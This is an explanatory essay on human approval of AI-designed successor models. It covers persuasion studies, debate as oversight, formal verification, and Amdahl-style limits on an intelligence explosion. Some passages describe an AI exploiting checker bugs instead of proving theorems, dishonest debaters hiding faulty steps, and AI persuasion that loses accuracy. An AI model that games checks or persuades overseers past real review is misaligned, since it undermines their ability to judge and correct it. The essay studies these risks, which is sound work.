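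People sometimes consent without much confidence. A director may approve a cheap experiment that will probably fail, because little is lost if it does. But the director will usually want good reasons to believe the design works and is safe before approving a large training run or a model that will design others.

### What makes a reason good

A reason for accepting a design is good to the extent that it would be missing if the design were bad. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

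odds that the design is good, given the evidence = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if it is good / chance of the evidence if it is bad)

Suppose engineers think a new training method has a 50% chance of being good. They run a test that 90% of good methods and 10% of bad ones pass. If the method passes, the probability that it is good rises to 90%. Now suppose they talk to the AI instead, and it convinces them 90% of the time when its method is good and 80% of the time when it is bad. Being convinced should raise the probability only to 53%. The engineers may feel as sure as they would after a passed test, but their confidence would not be justified.

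| Reason to accept the design | What the engineers have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Follow the AI's reasons and check them | It may be clear but false, or too long to follow |
| Tests | Choose what to measure | They show only what somebody thought to measure |
| Proof | Confirm that the proved statement is the one they care about | Few important claims about AI systems are exact enough to prove |
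| Track record | Count how earlier designs turned out | The new design may be unlike the earlier ones |
| Persuasion | Listen | It may work almost as well for bad designs |

### When explaining takes too long

The argument from confidence assumes that engineers accept a design once the AI has explained it. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that an explanation can fail even if both sides are honest, want it to succeed and communicate perfectly. They model explaining as a search:

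1. The explainer knows N concepts, one of which is new to the listener.
2. The listener already knows K of the others, but the explainer does not know which.
3. The explainer tries concepts one at a time. On reaching one that the listener knows, it can build a bridge from there to the new concept, and the explanation succeeds.
4. Every attempt costs time, so either side may give up.

In one of their examples, an engineer explains to a doctor a diagnostic program that combines the results of many simple decision procedures. If the engineer starts with the mathematics of training, the doctor won't follow. Comparing the program to asking several colleagues for a second opinion would work much better, but the engineer may not think of this before the consultation ends.

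If the explainer tries concepts in random order, the average number of attempts is:

N / (K + 1)

An explainer that knows 300 concepts and shares 9 of them with the listener needs 30 attempts on average. One that knows 3,000 and shares the same 9 needs 300. A more knowledgeable explainer can therefore find explaining harder, because more of what it might say means nothing to the listener.

It may also be sensible for the engineers not to start listening to the AI's explanation. In the model, the expected gain from the next attempt is the value of a successful explanation multiplied by the chance that this attempt succeeds. Suppose success would save the engineers 1,000 minutes of work and they expect to share 10 concepts with the AI. The first attempt is then worth about 33 minutes if the AI has 300 concepts to try, but only about 3 minutes if it has 3,000. If each attempt takes ten minutes,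 the engineers should listen to the AI with 300 concepts but not the one with 3,000, even though both could eventually make themselves understood.

Failed attempts also discourage people. A listener with no idea how much the two sides have in common should give the first attempt a one-in-two chance of success and, if that fails, the second only about a one-in-three chance. Someone confident that common ground exists has reason to keep trying for longer.

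The model probably exaggerates the problem for an AI talking to its own engineers. It holds the number of shared concepts fixed while the AI's knowledge grows, but an AI trained on human writing shares many concepts with its engineers. If the shared concepts grew in proportion, from 9 to 99, the AI with 3,000 concepts would need 30 attempts, the same as before. The model also assumes that the AI chooses starting points at random, which a good teacher wouldn't do. Dialogue has an advantage over a written report here, because the engineers can say that they understand the training data but not the mathematics, and that one sentence may rule out hundreds of bad starting points.

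In another respect the model is too optimistic, because its listener accepts any chain of concepts that leads to the new one, even though a real chain can contain a false link. Truong and colleagues warn that language models can produce compelling but spurious explanations, and that people who get used to them may stop asking for better ones. They still think a genuine explanation is worth more than trust, because people who understand an idea can adapt it and combine it with what they know. Engineers who know why a training method works are more likely to notice when the conditions it depends on no longer hold.

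### Track records

Truong and colleagues suggest relying on a track record where explanation fails. People trust calculators because they have always given the right answer, and hardly anyone asks how they work. People could come to trust an AI in a particular field in the same way.

An AI can build a track record without talking to its designers, but this is slow when failures are rare and serious. If it has produced n designs with no serious failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 30 sound designs, the true rate could still be nearly one in ten. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 sound designs. An AI can test that many on small models, but a company trains only a few large models a year, and a method that is safe on a small model may not be safe on a large one. When a successor takes over the design work,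 engineers also have to decide how much of its predecessor's record still applies.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, people can accept an AI's work without understanding it, trusting the AI or hearing an argument for the work. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. Writing such proofs used to be extremely laborious. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

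On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, which governs how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. It says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero has the form

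½ + it

where t is a real number and i is the square root of −1.

Alpöge, who had found the proof with Claude, chose the general approach, combining two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the right version of the full problem. After that, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The two talked over about six weeks of work, but nobody needed to talk to either of them to find out whether the result was right.

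Alpöge published no ordinary paper, only 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

- **The statement is right.** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
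- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared what Alpöge had proved with the version in Mathlib.
- **The proof is valid.** Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The checkers could contain bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding these bugs during 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had just built a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and the community used it on Alpöge's code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, points out that the result could now be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs.

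Human understanding of the proof came later and is still incomplete. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all the checks of the original proof passed on 21 November, and that a version of about 76,000 lines, posted on 25 November, passed too. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, which still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Even Alpöge had not mastered all the mathematics around the argument when the proof came out. Because the checkers could verify the proof, mathematicians did not have to wait for an explanation or take the AI on trust.

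### Why nobody can certify a safe successor this way

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easy it is to write the wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean produces a false statement, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

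Mathematicians agree on the exact wording of the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproven, but nobody has an agreed wording for "this successor is safe and better". Suppose engineers want to prove that a new model never gives harmful advice. They would need a definition of harm that covers medicine, law, money and everything else people ask about. The same sentence can help one person and harm another, so the definition would also have to account for who is asking. If the definition left out some kind of harm, a proof could still be valid, and the checkers would accept it even if the model gave advice that was harmful in that way.

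The claim is also partly about the world outside the computer, because whether advice is harmful depends on what people do with it. A proof would therefore rest on assumptions about their behaviour that no checker can confirm. The network itself is another obstacle, because nobody can yet explain in general how its numbers lead to what the model writes. The theorems of Löb and Rice are a smaller obstacle, because they do not rule out a proof about one particular model.

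Engineers can certify narrower claims, such as that a program never writes outside its own memory. They can also measure whether a successor is better in some respects. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to "anything you can definitely test", which includes making AI better at making AI. Williams is less sure, and thinks such ability may not reach far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. If Yudkowsky is right, an AI may be able to give engineers excellent evidence that its successor is more capable, but much weaker evidence that it is safe.

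### How well AI systems persuade

Engineers who cannot prove that a design is safe may end up listening to arguments for it, and AI systems are already good at arguing. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 people for short online debates, against either another person or GPT-4, on subjects such as school uniforms. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

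When GPT-4 had the personal details, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people who lacked such details. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 26% to 161%. An 81.2% increase in the odds means that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the cases where the two differed (1.812 / 2.812 ≈ 0.644). Without the details, GPT-4's persuasiveness did not differ significantly from people's.

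Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) withdraws the direct evidence for the conclusion readers drew from this, that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive. After they fixed a calculation error, the difference between GPT-4 with and without that information was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07, not 0.04).

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personalising the arguments helped only slightly. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which were instructed to change their minds about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

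GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. An AI that wants its design built therefore has a reason to ask for a meeting instead of sending a report, and the engineers have a reason to read a report before meeting with it.

The most effective instruction was to offer facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this instruction, and fewer than 10 under the others. The researchers also assessed the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that the methods of training and instruction that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Participants were responding to the amount of evidence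 they were given, which they had little chance to check in a nine-minute chat.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

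The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

| Persuader in the second experiment | Advantage over coached debaters |
|---|---|
| AI at full speed and length | 4.1 points |
| AI at human speed and length | 0.0 points |

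Engineers reviewing a training method are in a better position than these participants because they know the subject and can run experiments. Knowledge does seem to help a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue, but it was still 5.4 points among those who knew more. The AI's case should therefore be short and presented slowly enough for the engineers to check, which protects their judgement but takes longer.

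### Letting two AI systems argue

Engineers could also give the AI an opponent, as Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, a person decides who has won, and training rewards the winner. The researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, which would make honest argument the best way to win.

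Debate can let a judge check an argument that is too long for them to read in full. Suppose the case for a new training method has 1,000 steps, arranged as ten main claims, each resting on ten smaller claims, each of which rests on ten steps. The opponent picks the main claim it thinks is weakest, then the weakest claim under that, then the weakest step, so the judge has to rule on only one step. If the opponent is good at finding faults and the step it picked is sound, that is evidence for the whole argument. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect players, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any question in the complexity class PSPACE. This class is probably much larger than NP, which contains the questions such a judge can settle by reading only one side's answer.

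In 2024 Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues tested debate with imperfect debaters, using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. For language-model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Debaters optimised to be more persuasive also led judges to the right answer more often, the opposite of what happened in the political conversations. This is probably because the political participants heard only one side, while in the debates an equally able opponent had a reason to point out each false claim.

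Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2024 that debate helped weaker models judge stronger ones when the debaters had read something the judge had not. The results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the debaters and the judge had the same information. An engineer often has less information than the AI, as in the first case, because the AI may have read thousands of experiment logs that nobody else will open.

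A known weakness of debate is that a dishonest debater can build an argument so complicated that neither side can find the faulty step that both know exists. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that avoids this, provided that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the steps. That year, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute also outlined how a company might use debate to justify relying on an AI that does AI R&D. Their case requires four conditions, none of them established for today's systems: the AI is good at debating, good debating goes with honesty, the AI stays honest once it is at work, and the work can tolerate some errors.

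In a debate, most of the dialogue is between machines. A person listens to the part in dispute and gives a verdict, which takes much less human time than questioning the AI designer throughout its work.

### When a conversation warrants confidence

A conversation with the AI gives engineers good reason for confidence in its design if a bad design would probably have seemed worse in that conversation. A bad design is more likely to seem worse when the engineers choose the questions, can check the answers, and hear from someone trying to find fault with it.

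Suppose the engineers ask the AI what will happen if they halve a certain setting, and it predicts that training will become unstable after about 2,000 steps. They can run an experiment to check. If an AI that understood how its method behaves would always get such predictions right, and one that did not would get them right a third of the time, five correct predictions multiply the odds that the AI understands by 3⁵, or 243. Engineers who started at 50% should now be more than 99% sure that it does. The conversation justifies this confidence only because the engineers tested each answer with an experiment that could have proved it wrong.

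The same five questions are much less useful for judging whether the finished model will be safe, because the engineers cannot test that in an afternoon. Conversation can still reveal a risk that nobody had thought to measure, but it cannot replace the measurement. An engineer who leaves the meeting reassured, with nothing new to check, has little more reason for confidence than before.

### Calls to make consent compulsory

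So far consent has depended on each company's own rules, but some scientists want to make it a general requirement. The best-known call for this is the 2024 Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. Field and colleagues quote the statement: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval".

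An enforced rule of this kind would keep people necessary, but it would not by itself ensure that they had good reasons for their approval. An official could approve a design after a persuasive conversation instead of a careful review.

The 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were divided on limits of this kind, which they called red lines, although 20 of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. It is hard to define what counts as an AI improving itself. A broad definition would cover an agent that makes a piece of training code run slightly faster, and a company's agents may do that hundreds of times a day. A narrow one, such as a particular score on a particular test, is easier to enforce, but one forecaster said that the more concrete the red line, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion.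 Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or feared that a limit set too early would block useful work.

One former employee of a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed rule applies regardless of a design's merits or an AI's arguments for it. Almost all interviewees favoured transparency measures, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. Reporting would let outsiders see what a company's managers had approved, but wouldn't give outsiders the power to refuse it.

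## Would dependence on people prevent an intelligence explosion or only slow it?

A human step that takes the same time in every generation would limit the speed of an intelligence explosion but would not prevent one. AI systems might still double in capability every few weeks. Progress would slow if each generation needed more human work than the last, and it would stop if people refused to do their part. Companies have a growing incentive to remove the human step, so it may not last.

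### How much faster one generation can get

Suppose a company takes 100 days to get from one AI model to its successor. For 20 of those days, other work stops while the AI and the engineers discuss the design. The other 80 days are machine work, such as writing code, running experiments and training. If the machine work becomes ten times faster, it takes 8 days and the cycle takes 28. Even if the machine work took no time, the cycle would still take 20 days.

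This limit is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967 for computers that split a job among many processors. If *h* is the human share of the original time and the machine work becomes *s* times faster, then:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

As *s* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*h*. In the example, *h* is 0.2, so the whole cycle can never become more than five times faster.

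| Speed of machine work | Length of cycle | Speed-up | Share of cycle spent on discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 100 days | 1 | 20% |
| 10 times faster | 28 days | 3.6 | 71% |
| 100 times faster | 20.8 days | 4.8 | 96% |
| Infinitely fast | 20 days | 5 | 100% |

Once the machines are fast, the company gains more by shortening the discussion than by speeding up the machines further. Infinitely fast machines would cut only 8 more days from the 28-day cycle, while halving the discussion would cut 10.

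METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. That speedup is possible even with a human share this large, because the machine work would only have to become 2.7 times faster to halve the 100-day cycle.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people who work with AI agents. People do the thinking about whatever is new in a task, and adding agents does not speed that up. The paper also mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which says that people can use extra computing power to do more work in the same time. For example, the company could keep its 100-day cycle and have its agents test a thousand training methods instead of ten. Amdahl's law would still limit how often a successor could appear, but each one might be a bigger improvement on the last.

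### Why growth without bound needs ever shorter generations

Economists often model an intelligence explosion with an equation in which the pace of AI progress depends on how capable AI already is:

rate of progress = k × capability^r

If *r* is greater than 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. The point of such models is that progress might follow the curve closely for a while before something interrupts it.

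Ord objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous, as if a model could use every tiny gain the moment it appeared. In practice, a better training method helps with further research only once there is a model trained with it, so capability rises in steps. For a series of steps to reach a singularity, two things must be true:

1. The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period.
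2. The gains from all the generations add up to an unlimited total.

The second condition is fairly easy to meet, since adding the same small amount each time is enough, but the first is much harder. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which AI does the work of improving computer chips. Every doubling of chip speed makes the AI twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, and chip speed reaches infinity after four years.

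The same thing happens if the generations of an AI system take 100 days, 50 days, 25 days and so on:

100 + 50 + 25 + … = 100 / (1 − ½) = 200 days

The table compares this series with one in which human discussion keeps every generation from taking less than 20 days.

| Generation | Day it is finished, with no minimum | Day it is finished, with a 20-day minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 150 |
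| 3 | 175 | 175 |
| 4 | 187.5 | 195 |
| 5 | 193.8 | 215 |
| 10 | 199.8 | 315 |
| All of them | 200 | Never |

If each generation takes at least some fixed minimum time, only finitely many generations can be finished by any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so the total stays finite, even if every successor is a million times as capable as its parent.

Even if generation times have no minimum, a singularity can also fail to occur if they shrink too slowly. For example, times of 100 days, 100/2 days, 100/3 days and so on approach zero, but their sum grows without limit.

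Ord thinks the time between AI generations very probably has some minimum, whether or not people are involved, because training models and manufacturing chips take time. Human discussion would then be one delay among several.

### How fast growth can still be

Growth can be extremely fast without leading to a singularity. Suppose each successor is twice as capable as the last, meaning it can do twice as much research on the same chips. With a new generation every 20 days, capability doubles 18 times in a year and grows by a factor of 2¹⁸, or about 262,000. With the original 100-day cycle, it doubles three times in a year and grows by a factor of eight.

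The result depends on how much each generation adds. If every successor improves on the last by the same proportion, growth is exponential. If every successor adds the same amount, growth is linear. If the proportion increases with each generation, growth is faster than exponential, even with a 20-day minimum.

Ord considers constant proportional gains quite plausible, and describes how an explosion might then unfold. Progress starts out exponential, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over their work, generations get shorter and growth speeds up. When generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster pace, then levels off as AI approaches some upper limit. A lasting human step would slow the fast exponential phase and make it begin sooner.

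The human step might not make any difference for a long time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how progress might accelerate if AI did all of the research and nothing else held it back. By its figures, AI software takes about 4.5 months to double in quality at first, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

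Now suppose that every doubling also needs at least 20 days of discussion. The first eight doublings would take longer than that anyway, so people would first slow progress at the ninth, nearly 17 months after the start. By then, progress would already be almost nine times as fast as at the beginning. Chan and colleagues stress that the data behind their estimate are limited, and the true figures could be quite different.

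The first nuclear reactor shows how a delay can slow growth without stopping it. Yudkowsky uses it to introduce feedback, though he warns that AI need not behave like uranium. In Chicago in 1942, each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones. About 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, and the reaction would have died out without them. Because it depended on these late neutrons, it took two minutes to double. If the neutrons that arrived immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

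People might play a similar role to the late neutrons. If AI systems could almost sustain a series of improvements and people supplied the rest, the series would run at a human pace. A small further improvement might then let AI systems sustain it alone, and the pace could jump.

Even a steady speed-up could be dangerous. Ord's example is AI research running ten times as fast as it would with people alone, which would bring a decade of progress every year. By Amdahl's law, this is impossible if people account for more than a tenth of the original cycle. In the 100-day example, the company could reach at most five years of progress every year.

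### Overlapping and delegated discussions

If engineers can discuss the design while experiments run, the cycle takes only as long as the slower of the two activities. The 100-day cycle then starts at 80 days and falls to 20, instead of 28, once the machine work is ten times faster. Even faster machines would not shorten it further, because the discussion would still take 20 days.

To get below 20 days, the company would have to discuss several generations at once. Four teams could start their discussions five days apart, so that a new model appeared every five days. But if each design depends on decisions about the one before, the discussions have to happen one after another. Adding people to each team may not help either, because they have to spend time talking to one another.

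People may also take part in only some of the improvements. According to Ord, some improvements, such as changes to the software around a model, can feed back within seconds, while a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. An AI might rewrite its own tools many times a day without asking anyone, even if every large training run needed 20 days of discussion. But Ord expects the quickest improvements to run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

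If another AI could answer nine tenths of the questions as well as the engineers do, the 20 days would shrink to about two. Training time would then probably matter more, since Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can take three months or more. They also mention ways around this, such as repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training.

### When each generation needs more human work

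Discussion could also take longer as the models become more complicated. In Truong and colleagues' model of explanation, for example, an AI that knows more can need more attempts to make itself understood.

Suppose that each generation needs 10% more discussion than the last, starting from 20 days, and that the machine work takes no time. The company completes 10 generations in the first year and 31 in ten years, compared with 18 and 182 if discussion stayed at 20 days. Capability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

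Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, comes to a similar conclusion with an economic model. In the model, AI research consists of many tasks, some of which only people can do. Ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. If *h* is the share of tasks that only people can do, then however fast the machines become:

maximum research = research by people alone × (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

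Here σ (sigma) measures how well extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. At σ = 0, it cannot make up for any of the shortfall. If *h* is 20%, the maximum is then five times what people could do alone, the same as Amdahl's limit. With the same *h* and Tadepalli's main estimate for σ, 0.61, the maximum is about 62 times what people could do alone.

The appropriate value depends on what people contribute. An AI with poor judgement about which ideas are promising can partly compensate by testing more of them. Amdahl's stricter limit fits better when the AI needs people's permission, because no amount of testing can replace it.

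If *h* never falls, even a 62-fold increase in research is not enough for an explosion. Ideas keep getting harder to find after the amount of research has reached its maximum, so progress slows. Ord's result differs because it assumes that each generation brings the same proportional gain. A permanent human step therefore slows an explosion without preventing it if the same amount of human work is enough for every generation. The explosion fades if the human work has to grow with the difficulty of the research and the number of people does not grow with it.

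Tadepalli also shows that an explosion can happen without AI taking over every task. The human share of the work only has to shrink fast enough, even if it never reaches zero, while AI systems become efficient enough to do more and more research on the same chips. To estimate how fast the human share is shrinking, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes that a model can do any task shorter than its horizon. Under that assumption, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work.

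Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published estimates:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Explosion | 49% |
| No explosion, because efficiency rose too slowly | 37% |
| No explosion, because the human share shrank too slowly | 7% |
| No explosion, for both reasons | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power that training and experiments need. Still, human tasks were too persistent in only 14% of the simulations, which suggests human tasks are a less likely obstacle than slow gains in efficiency.

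This result has little bearing on permission, however. A director can approve a training run in a minute, so approval would be among the first tasks AI could take over if task length were the measure. But only people can give approval as long as they keep that power for themselves.

### Would the human step last?

As machine work gets faster, companies have more reason to remove the human step. A company that dropped the 20 days of discussion would get its next model 20% sooner in the original 100-day cycle, but 71% sooner once the cycle had fallen to 28 days. If each generation doubled capability, a company with a minimum cycle of 10 days would complete 36 doublings in a year, while a competitor with a minimum of 20 days would complete 18.

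Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 expected people's part in the work to shrink. Seventeen of the 25 described a gradual progression towards automated research, which the study divides into three stages:

1. **Speed-up:** AI makes researchers faster, but they still have to oversee its work, which limits the pace.
2. **Collaboration:** AI does parts of the research alone, while people set the overall direction.
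3. **Full automation:** AI carries out complete cycles of research.

One professor predicted that people would be the bottleneck at the last stage, and that companies would do all they could to "remove the humans". A researcher at a leading company called human time "one massive binding constraint", but thought it would stop limiting progress once models could evaluate their own answers well enough.

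Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between thinking of research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected the first to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones.

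Neither group is neutral. Interviewees at the companies said they had watched progress overtake earlier objections, but some sceptics pointed out that these companies benefit from exaggerating what their systems can do. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to take jobs there. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and in which talking about an intelligence explosion can damage a person's reputation.

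The interviews are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited a non-random sample of 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. The interviews also took place before AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies.

In some more recent forecasts, the human step disappears soon. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a more than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Chan and colleagues, including Clark, write that full automation of AI research within a few years "should be taken seriously". Anthropic says that an AI able to design its successor alone is "not inevitable".

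The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious. It says that experts disagree about how much automation would speed up AI research, and that tests of AI agents leave out some obstacles researchers face, such as unclear goals and long waits to learn whether a new method has helped. The report cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated an 18% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, even supposing that AI outperformed people on month-long research projects.

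### Organisations and the pace of change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that how quickly AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on how capable AI becomes. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks.

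This is compatible with the professor's prediction that companies would remove the humans, because a company can use a new model for its own research long before hospitals or courts have adapted to it. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin inside a company while most of society changed slowly. Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously.

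The rest of society could still slow the company down. It needs customers or investors to pay for its chips, and it may need permission to build a data centre. The company's own habits could also slow it. If managers meet once a month to choose which models to train, faster agents will not make them meet more often. But a company can reschedule its meetings much more easily than a country can reform its drug trials.

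Kapoor and colleagues do not assume that such obstacles are permanent. After identifying one, they would ask whether it could be reduced, for example by making clinical trials faster and more efficient. A company could ask the same about its own reviews and find that some add little.

Kapoor and colleagues' stronger argument for a lasting human role is that AI does much better on tasks whose results are easy to check than on open-ended ones, and that this gap is growing. If the gap stays wide, companies will need people to judge open-ended research, whatever their policy. Kapoor and colleagues plan to keep testing agents on such research as models improve, which should show whether the gap is closing.

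### Limits that people have to choose

People can read and talk only so fast, and no company can change that, but this limits an AI only while it has to deal with people. If it needs their knowledge or judgement, the limit lasts until it can get these some other way. If it needs only their permission, the limit lasts as long as people require it to get permission and can enforce a refusal.

The reactor in Chicago had both kinds of limit. Some of the neutrons were naturally delayed, without anyone having to act. The other limit depended on the decisions of the physicists, who inserted rods that absorbed neutrons, pulled one out a little at a time, and shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

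A rule that a person must approve every successor may do little to slow an explosion, because it sets no minimum time for approval. If approval takes a month at first, competition could reduce it to an hour, and then lead people to sign the form without reading it. A compulsory waiting period would be harder to erode. Ord mentions other options, such as a limit on how much capability may increase in a month and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider similar limits and prepare ways to pause particular research in data centres.

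Such limits are hard to keep if only some companies observe them, since the others can pull ahead. According to Scientific American, Anthropic has said that the world would benefit from being able to "slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI, but that option requires more than one company's consent. Chan and colleagues recommend developing tools to check that companies and countries keep to any agreement, but warn that a government could abuse its powers by slowing every company except one it favours.

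Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which would show whether the human steps were getting shorter. A short stretch of data could not show whether generation times would keep falling or reach a minimum, but a fall from 100 days to 30 at one company would give a government reason to ask which steps the company had dropped.

Human review could also lose its value before anyone removed it. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems. If engineers no longer understood the designs, a 20-day review would still delay each successor by 20 days but would be much less likely to catch a dangerous one.
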